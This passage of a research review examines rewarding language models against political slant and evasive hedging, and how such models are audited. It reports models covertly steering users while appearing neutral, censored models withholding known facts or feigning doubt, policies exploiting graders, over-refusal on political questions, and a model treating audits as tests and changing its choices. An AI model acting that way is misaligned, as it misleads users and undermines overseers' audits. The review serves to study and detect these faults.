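*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested the eight-billion-parameter Tülu models for a different fault, confident false answers. These rose to 3.83% after reinforcement learning, 13.7 times the rate in the original model and 37% above the rate after preference training. Each study found that reinforcement learning worsened the fault it measured. They differ on preference training, which increased abstention on unanswerable questions in the other study but increased confident errors in this one. Preference training may teach a model to recognise obviously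 unanswerable questions while making its other answers more confident.

Counting hedges in a model's written reasoning can give a wrong picture of how much doubt its final answer expresses. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) counted expressions such as "maybe" in reasoning before and after training. A method that trains a model on its own outputs reduced them substantially, while GRPO made their number much more variable. But Kirichenko and colleagues found that models often express doubt in their reasoning and then give a definite final answer, so a user who sees only that answer doesn't learn of the doubt.

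### Fence-sitting and false balance

A reward for neutrality can instead encourage evasion. If the grader penalizes any sign of a lean, the safest answer presents two sides, adds caveats and takes no position. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* includes a fence-sitting guard meant to prevent this.

Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, found a similar pattern in existing models. They gave three older models 353 opinions on climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism, and asked whether each model agreed, disagreed or was neutral. The models agreed with users less often than earlier models but gave more neutral answers. Aldahlawi and colleagues attribute both changes to developers' efforts against sycophancy, although comparing different models can't establish the cause.

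The translated opinions give better evidence that much of this neutrality was unjustified. Claude 3.5 Haiku was neutral on 93% of the opinions in English and 52% of the same opinions in Arabic. The evidence about climate change is the same in both languages, so the model must have been neutral too often in English or not often enough in Arabic.

Fence-sitting becomes false balance when the evidence favours one side. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) tries to prevent this in its instructions to large models judging encyclopaedia articles. Under these instructions, a neutral article should present significant viewpoints in proportion, without exaggerating fringe views or stating seriously contested claims as facts. The rules are sensible, but a judge can apply them only if it can already identify which views are fringe and which claims are seriously contested.

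Hedging can also be politically biased. A model might describe one party's record plainly and attach "critics dispute this" to every achievement of the other. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* counts such selective caveats as a form of covert bias. A developer can look for this bias by computing the two hedging rates separately for claims that help each side.

### Should a model state its own view?

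Developers' policies, including Anthropic's traits for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, lean towards reticence on contested political questions. Developers also face government pressure. In July 2025 the White House required federal contractors to provide "ideologically neutral" AI, as *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Stray and colleagues base their case for neutrality on its purpose, which in mediation is to keep both sides willing to trust the same person. They argue that an information source trusted by everyone is better than rival sources that each serve one camp, although they don't think every AI system has to be neutral.

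Their survey tested whether people would accept such a source, using Stray's earlier definition of neutrality as equal and high approval. In the survey, 7,434 people rated answers to 20 disputed American policy questions, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
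| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Balanced answers therefore reduced approval only slightly on average. The drop was much larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one on their own side. People rarely disliked balanced answers, but those who did were more likely to complain of false balance. One participant wrote that there were "not two sides of this coin" on school vouchers. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions about values, so this complaint would be stronger on a factual question.

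The main argument for stating a view is that a model can still lean to one side when it withholds its view. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* found that leading models often answered much like a model instructed to appear neutral while steering the user. A user can discount an open opinion more easily than a hidden one. The paper also argues that a strong stance isn't biased in itself, as long as the speaker applies the same standards to both sides. Some users also prefer directness, including a participant in Stray's survey who liked that Grok gave its answer on gun control immediately.

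This argument assumes that the model has a stable view to disclose. In tests by Aldahlawi and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed with 153 of the 353 opinions in French but 7 in Portuguese. Disclosing an opinion that depends so heavily on the language of the question would do little to help the user detect a slant, and might persuade them anyway.

Reticence therefore seems the better default on questions of value, provided the model is open about it. "I don't take sides on abortion, but these are the strongest arguments" is candid and useful, and a stance classifier shouldn't label it evasive. On a factual question, the model should say which side the evidence supports. Claiming that the evidence is unclear in order to avoid offending someone is evasive.

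### Labelling the questions first

A developer can have people label each training question as settled or open before the policy answers it. This takes little time because the questions are few and don't change during training. Political Consistency Training used 1,000 prompts, which one person could label in about 17 hours at a minute each. The grader would then mark down hedges only on settled questions.

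*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed version, which the company Forum AI built to evaluate answers about the news. A large model classifies the question by type and then applies the standard for that type. A "should" question calls for a balanced answer that doesn't steer the user. A question with a false premise calls for a correction. If the user asks for one side's case, making that case counts as neutral and refusing counts as a failure.

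The judge reached an F1 of 0.86 against experts' verdicts on 159 answers. Two experts working separately had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. A large model can therefore apply such rules fairly well. The question labels' contribution is unclear, because Goldfarb and colleagues compared their method with simpler judges only on the quality of cited sources. They also used the judge for evaluation, so nobody had trained a policy to exploit it.

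Errors in question labels bias training. If someone wrongly marks a question as settled, the reward favours false certainty every time the policy answers it, and more samples don't remove the bias. Many questions also mix settled and open parts. For example, it is settled that the shooting in Beijing happened, but the death toll is still an open question. Labels therefore work better when they apply to individual claims instead of whole questions.

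### Giving the classifier evidence

A classifier could also receive a short summary of the evidence along with the question and answer. For the Beijing question, the summary would state that troops fired on people and that estimates of the death toll range from 200 to a few thousand. The classifier could then accept a hedge about the number and penalize a hedge about the shooting.

The developer could teach the classifier to use the summary by pairing the same answer with two different evidence summaries and giving the two examples opposite labels. The answer's style would then not help predict the label. This method would need an encoder that accepts longer texts. As with an answer key, whoever wrote the summaries would also decide what counted as disputed.

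*A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (2026) uses a similar comparison to find unnecessary caution. A model expands a project draft into a report, and a judge compares the two, counting doubts and disclaimers that the draft doesn't support. The judge counts distinct claims instead of hedging words, so one doubt repeated in three sentences counts once. A judge could also do the reverse and count doubts that appear in the evidence but not in the answer.

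Even with evidence, it will sometimes be unclear whether a hedge is justified, and a judge's score should reflect that. Suppose the judge assigns a 60% probability to the hedged answer being better than the firm one. Using scores of 0.6 and 0.4 as rewards would multiply the odds of the hedged answer by about 7 in the KL-penalised solution with β at 0.1. An overconfident judge that gave 0.99 and 0.01 would multiply them by about 18,000. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) corrects a judge's probabilities by averaging over the order of the options and fitting two parameters to a small labelled set, then uses the result as the reward.

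### Rewarding substance separately

A separate reward for substance discourages fence-sitting, but it can also lead a policy to drop more of its justified hedges. The helpfulness judge in Political Consistency Training scored extreme hedging near the bottom of its scale, alongside refusals. When a policy is trained with such a judge, both rewards favor dropping hedges.

The substance score should therefore give credit for information about uncertainty. "Estimates run from several hundred to a few thousand, and nobody has made an independent count" gives the user more information than a single figure would. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) has a language model grade honesty on a scale that puts answers that identify exactly where they may be wrong in the same category as correct, confident ones. The scale treats unspecific doubt as a separate, weaker case.

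But specific wording doesn't prove that the doubt is sincere. A censored model could learn to write "I'm not sure who headed Xinjiang's government in 2009, though I know the post existed", which is precise but still evasive. Detecting this requires evidence about the model itself. The developer could ask the same question in several languages and wordings and check whether any answer includes the name. For questions with an answer key, the Brier reward also removes the incentive to feign doubt.

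## How have the trained models been audited, and what did the audits find?

A high score from the grader that trained a model is weak evidence that the model improved, because training raises that score whether or not the answers get better. In the earlier toy example, the average score rose sharply, but most of the final answers still left out the shooting in Beijing. A second classifier trained on the same synthetic examples would be a poor check, because it could learn to reward the same tone.

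An audit therefore needs a grader trained on different examples, or a test of something else, such as factual accuracy. Independent graders can still give different estimates of the size of an effect, as the four judges in Political Consistency Training did.

No one seems to have published an audit of a model trained against a small stance classifier. The main public audits cover commercial chatbots and openly released Chinese models, and the developers of both disclose little about the rewards they used in training. These audits are most useful here as tests of auditing methods.

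### Paired prompts

Slant is often easier to find by comparing two answers than by reading one. The evaluation in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives a model pairs of requests that approach the same issue from opposing sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, stories, jokes and requests for evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures.

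Even-handedness is the share of pairs in which both answers are helpful and have similar depth, engagement and evidence. The opposing-perspectives measure is the share of answers that acknowledge the other side through caveats, expressions of uncertainty or a plain account of its arguments. The refusal rate is the share of requests the model declines.

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
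|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest even-handedness score, at 97%, and GPT-5 scored 89%.

Even-handedness and how often a model mentions the other side should be reported separately, because models can match on one and differ on the other. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 were almost equally even-handed, but Opus mentioned the other side considerably more often. Doing so isn't clearly better or worse, since a user who asks for the best case for a policy may not want the case against it, while a user who asks whether the policy works probably needs both. The second measure also counts caveats whether or not they are justified, so a developer can't use it to show that a model has kept its justified hedges.

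Paired prompts also miss faults that the two answers share. If a model invents a statistic for each side, the pair can still look even-handed. Equally empty answers should fail because the definition requires both to be helpful, but the grader has to notice that they are empty.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows that a capable grader may not notice when an answer fails to address the request. Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts, and GPT-5 differed most from the original grader on Llama 4. When Anthropic's staff read the answers, they found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. This is the same mistake as rewarding a direct but empty answer, and GPT-5 made it even though nobody had trained a policy to fool it.

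The choice of main grader is also a weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its own answers, and Anthropic trains Claude with rewards for political traits that resemble the standard used in the test. To check for bias, Anthropic compared Sonnet's grades with those of other models. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet on 92% of even-handedness judgements, and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed on 94%. In a similar evaluation with human graders, agreement was only 85%. The models agreed more often than people did, but they can share a mistake, so higher agreement doesn't show that they were right more often.

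Agreement between the graders looks weaker for whole models than for single pairs. Sonnet's and GPT-5's overall even-handedness scores for the models correlated at 0.86, and their scores for opposing perspectives correlated at 0.76. With only six models compared, correlations of this size mean the ranking could change with the grader. The gap between Llama 4 and the leaders is large enough to take seriously, unlike the three-point spread among the top four models.

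The scores also describe a finished product more than a training method. Anthropic tested Claude with its usual system prompt (the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation), which included an instruction to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. Such instructions can change a model's scores considerably, as they did for Claude Opus 4.7 in the test described earlier, so testing a model without them would better isolate the effect of a reward.

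Anthropic now reports on political bias in its system cards, the documents that accompany its new models. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that the model was substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives. It also reports that Claude Sonnet 5, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had results on bias and integrity similar to those of earlier Anthropic models. These comparisons can reveal a sudden change between releases but not its cause, because many parts of the training change at once.

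### Five kinds of political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five questions range in wording from emotionally charged liberal, through neutral, to emotionally charged conservative. Among the questions about the southern border of the United States, for example, the neutral one asks about security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, and the charged conservative one begins, "Our country is being invaded."

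GPT-5 thinking graded the answers on five axes.

| Axis | What counts as bias |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's view in political terms, beyond disagreeing about facts |
| User escalation | Repeating and amplifying the user's political stance |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own |
| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one side where several views are legitimate and the user didn't ask for one side |
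| Political refusals | Declining a political question without a valid reason |

Separate axes help a developer because each fault needs a different correction. A single "slanted" label would group a model that flatters angry users with one that leaves out an argument, although a reward might fix one fault and worsen the other.

The overall bias score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst scores for OpenAI's older models were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The rubric is strict, since even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. Bias was low on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate on charged ones. Charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did.

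When bias appeared, it was usually personal opinion, asymmetric coverage or escalation. Refusals are the easiest fault to detect, but they were rare in these models, so a stance classifier designed mainly to catch them would have missed most of the bias.

OpenAI also ran the grader on a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT use has nothing to do with politics, so a rate for political questions alone would be more informative. If one response in 100 were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of the political responses were biased.

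OpenAI's test has the same independence problem as Anthropic's, because GPT-5 thinking both grades and is graded. OpenAI also based the axes and reference answers on its own Model Spec. The test can therefore show whether a model follows OpenAI's idea of objectivity, but someone with a different idea would need different reference answers.

### Checks against known facts

Neither company's bias test measures accuracy directly, and a model can become less accurate as it becomes more forthcoming. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports an example from outside politics. When answering factual questions without looking anything up, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5, which a grader that counted only evasions would have scored as an improvement. But Mythos 5.1 gave more incorrect answers as well as more correct ones, and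 its net accuracy was slightly lower, though within the margin of error.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, built a factual test on the subjects that a stance reward is meant to make models discuss openly. They had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 topics that Chinese models tend to censor, including Tiananmen, Falun Gong and Xinjiang. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times. The researchers kept the 100 questions it answered least accurately, with limits to keep every topic represented, then set aside 10 for tuning and used the other 90 for the test.

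To make the answer key, they collected 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't censor these subjects, and split the answers into individual facts. They kept a fact only if it appeared in at least three of the 20 answers and another model, Gemini 3 Flash, confirmed it. The key contains more than 1,500 facts. For the question about symbols people use to remember Tiananmen, the key lists candles, the Goddess of Democracy and the image of Tank Man, among others.

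Gemini 3 Flash first checks whether an answer is a refusal. If it isn't, Gemini marks each fact in the answer key as mentioned, not mentioned or contradicted. Suppose the key has ten facts for a question. An answer that mentions four and omits six has the same number of mentioned facts as one that mentions four, omits two and contradicts four, but the second is much worse for the reader.

The researchers also pooled ten answers to each question, counting a fact as revealed if the answers mentioned it correctly more often than they contradicted it. By this measure, the smaller of the two main models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, revealed 26% of the facts before fine-tuning and 73% after fine-tuning on general examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics. Those examples couldn't have taught the model these facts, so it must have learned them earlier and withheld them.

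That difference lets an auditor estimate what the model knows, which a stance score can't do. Two methods of drawing out that knowledge need no training. One puts 16 questions with truthful answers in the conversation before asking the sensitive one. The other drops the usual chat format and has the model continue a written transcript in which a censored chatbot has just declined to answer and an "Unbiased AI" is about to reply. No method removed every falsehood, but these two also worked on three much larger Chinese models, all of which had honesty scores below 30 out of 100 without them.

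If training the smaller model against a stance classifier brings out withheld knowledge, the share of facts in its ordinary answers should rise from 26% towards 73%. If the stance score rises but the share stays near 26%, the model has probably learned only the style.

Comparing a model before and after training with the stance reward requires a control, because unrelated training may also make the model more honest. Casademunt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard set of ordinary instructions and answers, made the models more truthful, so further training of almost any kind may weaken censorship. The source of the training text still matters, since training on the same questions with answers written by DeepSeek made the models less honest.

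The testbed has some limits as an audit tool. It uses questions that Qwen3-32B answered badly, so the scores don't estimate how often the models mislead users in general. The key depends on what GPT-4.1-mini knows. The fact count also misses invented details that contradict nothing in the key, such as a made-up number of patients at one hospital, although these may lower the separate honesty score. This is a serious gap when the reward being audited may encourage overconfidence.

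In one simple test for falsehood, a censored model judged the accuracy of its own answers, presented as if another model had written them, and did nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini. Asking for a confession was less reliable, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. These results exclude answers on which the honesty measures conflicted, so they probably overstate performance on half-true answers. A developer could still use a copy of the model saved before training as an inexpensive check on what the trained model asserts.

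### Changes of language and context

The complaint that R1 1776 reverts to the official line on Taiwan in Chinese shows why testing in one language is not enough. In October 2026, Ozerov tested 25 models, most of them Chinese or American, on hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China in English, Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese, Russian and Spanish. He also varied the stated deployment location, the answer format and the software around the model.

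The scale runs from −1 to +1, where +1 is the most pro-China and 0 is a mixed answer. An answer has a "pro-China lean" if it agrees with official positions, describes the government favourably from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, or argues for government authority. The scale measures stance, not truth, so an accurate statement that reflected well on the government could count as a lean. For that reason, a developer shouldn't train a model to push the score as low as possible.

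An audit can score refusals as 0 or +1, or leave them out, and the choice can reverse the result. For example, a hypothetical model might refuse half the questions, answer 30% critically and give the official line on the other 20%.

| Treatment of refusals | Average score |
|---|---|
| Scored as 0 | −0.10 |
| Scored as +1 | +0.40 |
| Left out | −0.20 |

The same model looks either mildly critical of China or clearly favourable to it, depending on whether the auditor counts silence as neutral. Ozerov lets readers switch between three ways of treating silence.

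Recent Chinese models other than DeepSeek's rarely refused and more often endorsed the official position. Most models tested, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, but the differences were much larger for Chinese models. Answers in Simplified Chinese, used on the mainland, were also slightly more favourable than those in Traditional Chinese, used mainly in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

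One explanation for the language effect is that models infer where the user is and answer as people there would expect. To test this, Ozerov told models that a company in a particular country had deployed them internally. Some gave answers more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. Because this test changed the stated setting, the language effect isn't only due to what models have learned from texts in each language.

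Requiring a yes-or-no answer sometimes changed the results substantially. It also made models more likely to reason about the test's expected answer. Running Chinese models inside coding-agent software usually made them refuse and state official positions less often. A developer who trains and tests with the same plain question format could miss all these effects.

Some fine-tuned versions of Qwen had a weaker lean than the original, but the old positions could resurface. Ozerov found that decision models, which produce quick structured outputs for jobs such as classification, assigned high probabilities to some pro-China positions. An auditor should therefore test both the grader and the policy in several languages. If the classifier scores a Chinese translation of a slanted answer higher than the English original, training in both languages could teach the model to keep its slant in Chinese.

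The lean also appeared in some routine tasks that weren't about politics. Models, including OpenAI's latest image model, inserted official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. A list of political questions wouldn't catch this, so an audit also needs some ordinary tasks.

### Separating engagement from stance

A model that refuses everyone and a model that tells each user what they want to hear may both have a neutral average score. To tell them apart, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* first records whether a system takes a position and then scores only the positions it takes. The experiment consisted of 7,500 conversations with six systems. In most conversations, a scripted user revealed a view over seven messages, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer.

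GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 labeled the answers as taking a position, refusing, or asserting a default, which means stating one side as if it were simply correct. A balanced answer counts as taking a position only if the system presents the balance as its own view.

This rule suits a study of whether the system commits itself, but it would make a poor reward for honest answers. A model could avoid the "refusing" label by adding "I think" to a survey of both sides, without giving the user any more information. The rule also explains why refusal rates from different audits can look contradictory. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 92% of the time on abortion in this study, while Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5% of requests in Anthropic's test. The models differ, but so does the definition of refusal, which is a failure to give a personal view in this study and a failure to help with a request in Anthropic's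 test.

On abortion, a score of 0 means it should always be illegal, and 10 means it should always be legal. The last column gives the lowest and highest average among users with different views, counting only answers that took a side or a middle position.

| System | Refusals | Range of average stance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
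| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | No positions taken |

Claude's answers differed between users mainly in whether they took a position. Claude took one in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and only about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Because there were so few positions to compare, the evidence on whether their content also changed with the user is weak.

All the systems moved towards the user's view on the low-stakes question of whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so their restraint on abortion doesn't come from an inability to adapt. On climate change, four systems gave nearly the same answer to everyone. Grok averaged 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it knew nothing about the user, but 6.8 with strong sceptics. Gemma kept to the consensus when it took a position, but with sceptics it took one only a little over half the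 time.

A stance classifier that scores answers one at a time would miss much of this, because the fault appears only when an auditor compares the model's answers to the same question across users with different histories.

The same approach detected a change between two releases of Grok. Their averages on abortion were close when refusals were scored at the midpoint, at 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3. But when Grok 3 took a position with strongly liberal users, it averaged 9.2, while Grok 4.3's averages with the same users were between 3.9 and 4.7. Grok 4.3 still moved towards conservatives. Grok 3 is no longer available to query, so the comparison was possible only because someone had saved its conversations.

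The two judges agreed on 93.9% of the labels (kappa 0.885), and their stance scores correlated at 0.92. Agreement varied considerably by topic, and the correlation was only 0.40 on gun control. Both judges were also among the systems under test, but the main results held with either judge alone.

The judges have been checked less thoroughly against human judgement. The study's author hand-scored 700 abortion answers from an earlier GPT release. The judges gave a stance score to only 145 of these, and their average was within one point of the author's score for 78% of them. They excluded the other 555 as refusals or disputed cases, but the author had scored 208 of those slightly in favour of legality. Apparently an answer can lean slightly without the judges counting it as a position, so an audit that excludes all refusals would miss that lean.

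### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in an audit as it does elsewhere, but Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives reason to doubt this. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour, and a judge then scored each one. A score of 6 or more out of 10 means that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of the transcripts scored that high, compared with 32% for Opus 5.

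The audit wasn't about political answers. cheema points out that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. It could have made the model more careful, or had only a trivial effect. The sensible precaution for political audits is to make some questions look ordinary. Putting scripted small talk before the question helps, but grading a sample of real traffic, as OpenAI did, helps more.

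### An audit protocol for the classifier-as-reward design

A developer who trains a model against a stance classifier could combine six checks. The developer has to prepare for them before training, because the preparation depends on the starting model. The developer saves a copy of that model, uses the methods for drawing out withheld facts to find which test questions it can answer, and has people mark each question as settled or open. The developer then gives a control model the same amount of training on unrelated material.

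The independent grader should come from a different model family, use labels that its builders tested on human-written answers, and receive a summary of the evidence. It scores answers from the starting model, the control and the trained model in random order, with the source of each answer hidden. If the training classifier shows a large gain and the independent grader a small one, people should read the answers on which the two disagree most.

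Style-swapped answers test whether the classifier rewards tone. For each question, the developer prepares four answers: direct and informative, direct but empty, roundabout but informative, and roundabout and empty. With the toy classifier from earlier, changing the style while keeping the information raises the score by 0.53 on average, whereas adding the information while keeping the style raises it by only 0.30. That classifier would therefore fail the test, which the developer can run before training a policy on it.

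The factual checks need a fourth category, beyond the three in the censored-facts testbed, for specific claims that the evidence doesn't support. Results should be reported separately for questions the starting model could answer and questions it couldn't. A good reward should bring out more facts on the first group without increasing made-up claims on the second. A combined accuracy figure could hide such an increase, because newly revealed facts might outnumber the made-up claims.

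Comparing hedging rates before and after training shows whether the model has dropped justified hedges along with evasive ones. An audit can use the two-rate measure from the last section and also split the results by which political side each claim helps. With 100 open questions, a hedging rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the test would detect a collapse in hedging but could miss a gradual decline.

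Human raters should come from several political sides and rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them. For disputes about values, Stray's standard of equal and high approval is a reasonable target. People often accept wrong answers that are well argued, so approval shouldn't decide factual questions, and raters need to see the evidence.

Testing checkpoints throughout training shows when a fault begins. In the experiments with planted flaws described earlier, shortcuts emerged between steps 68 and 478, so testing only the final model could miss a much better earlier checkpoint. Repeating the checks every 50 steps would be a reasonable start, and an automated auditor like the one Rosu and Wang trained could follow up suspicious results with new questions. But if the developer keeps choosing the checkpoint that the independent grader scores highest, that grader gradually becomes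 part of the selection and stops being independent. The developer should therefore keep one set of questions and one grader unused until the final model is ready.

No one has published results from any of these checks on a model trained against a small stance classifier. The table compares the two closest models, from Political Consistency Training and from Hoffmann and colleagues, with the nearest work on other models or on graders.

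| Check | The two closest models | Nearest other work |
|---|---|---|
| Independent grader | Done for both, though Hoffmann's training grader and test judge were both Google models | Anthropic's comparison of graders |
| Style-swapped answers | No published result | Tests of learned reward models |
| Factual checks | Hoffmann's team noted invented facts, but a test like the censored-facts one is missing | Casademunt and colleagues, on censored models |
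| Hedging rates before and after | Only a count of opposing views for Political Consistency Training | Abstention at each training stage of Tülu 3 |
| Human raters from several political sides | No published survey of the trained models' answers | Stray's survey, on prepared answers |
| Checkpoints along the run | No published audit by an independent grader | Rubric-trained models in medicine and science |

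The style-swap test would be the easiest to add because it needs only the classifier and a few hundred short answers, not a trained policy. If the result were bad, researchers could avoid paying for the training run.
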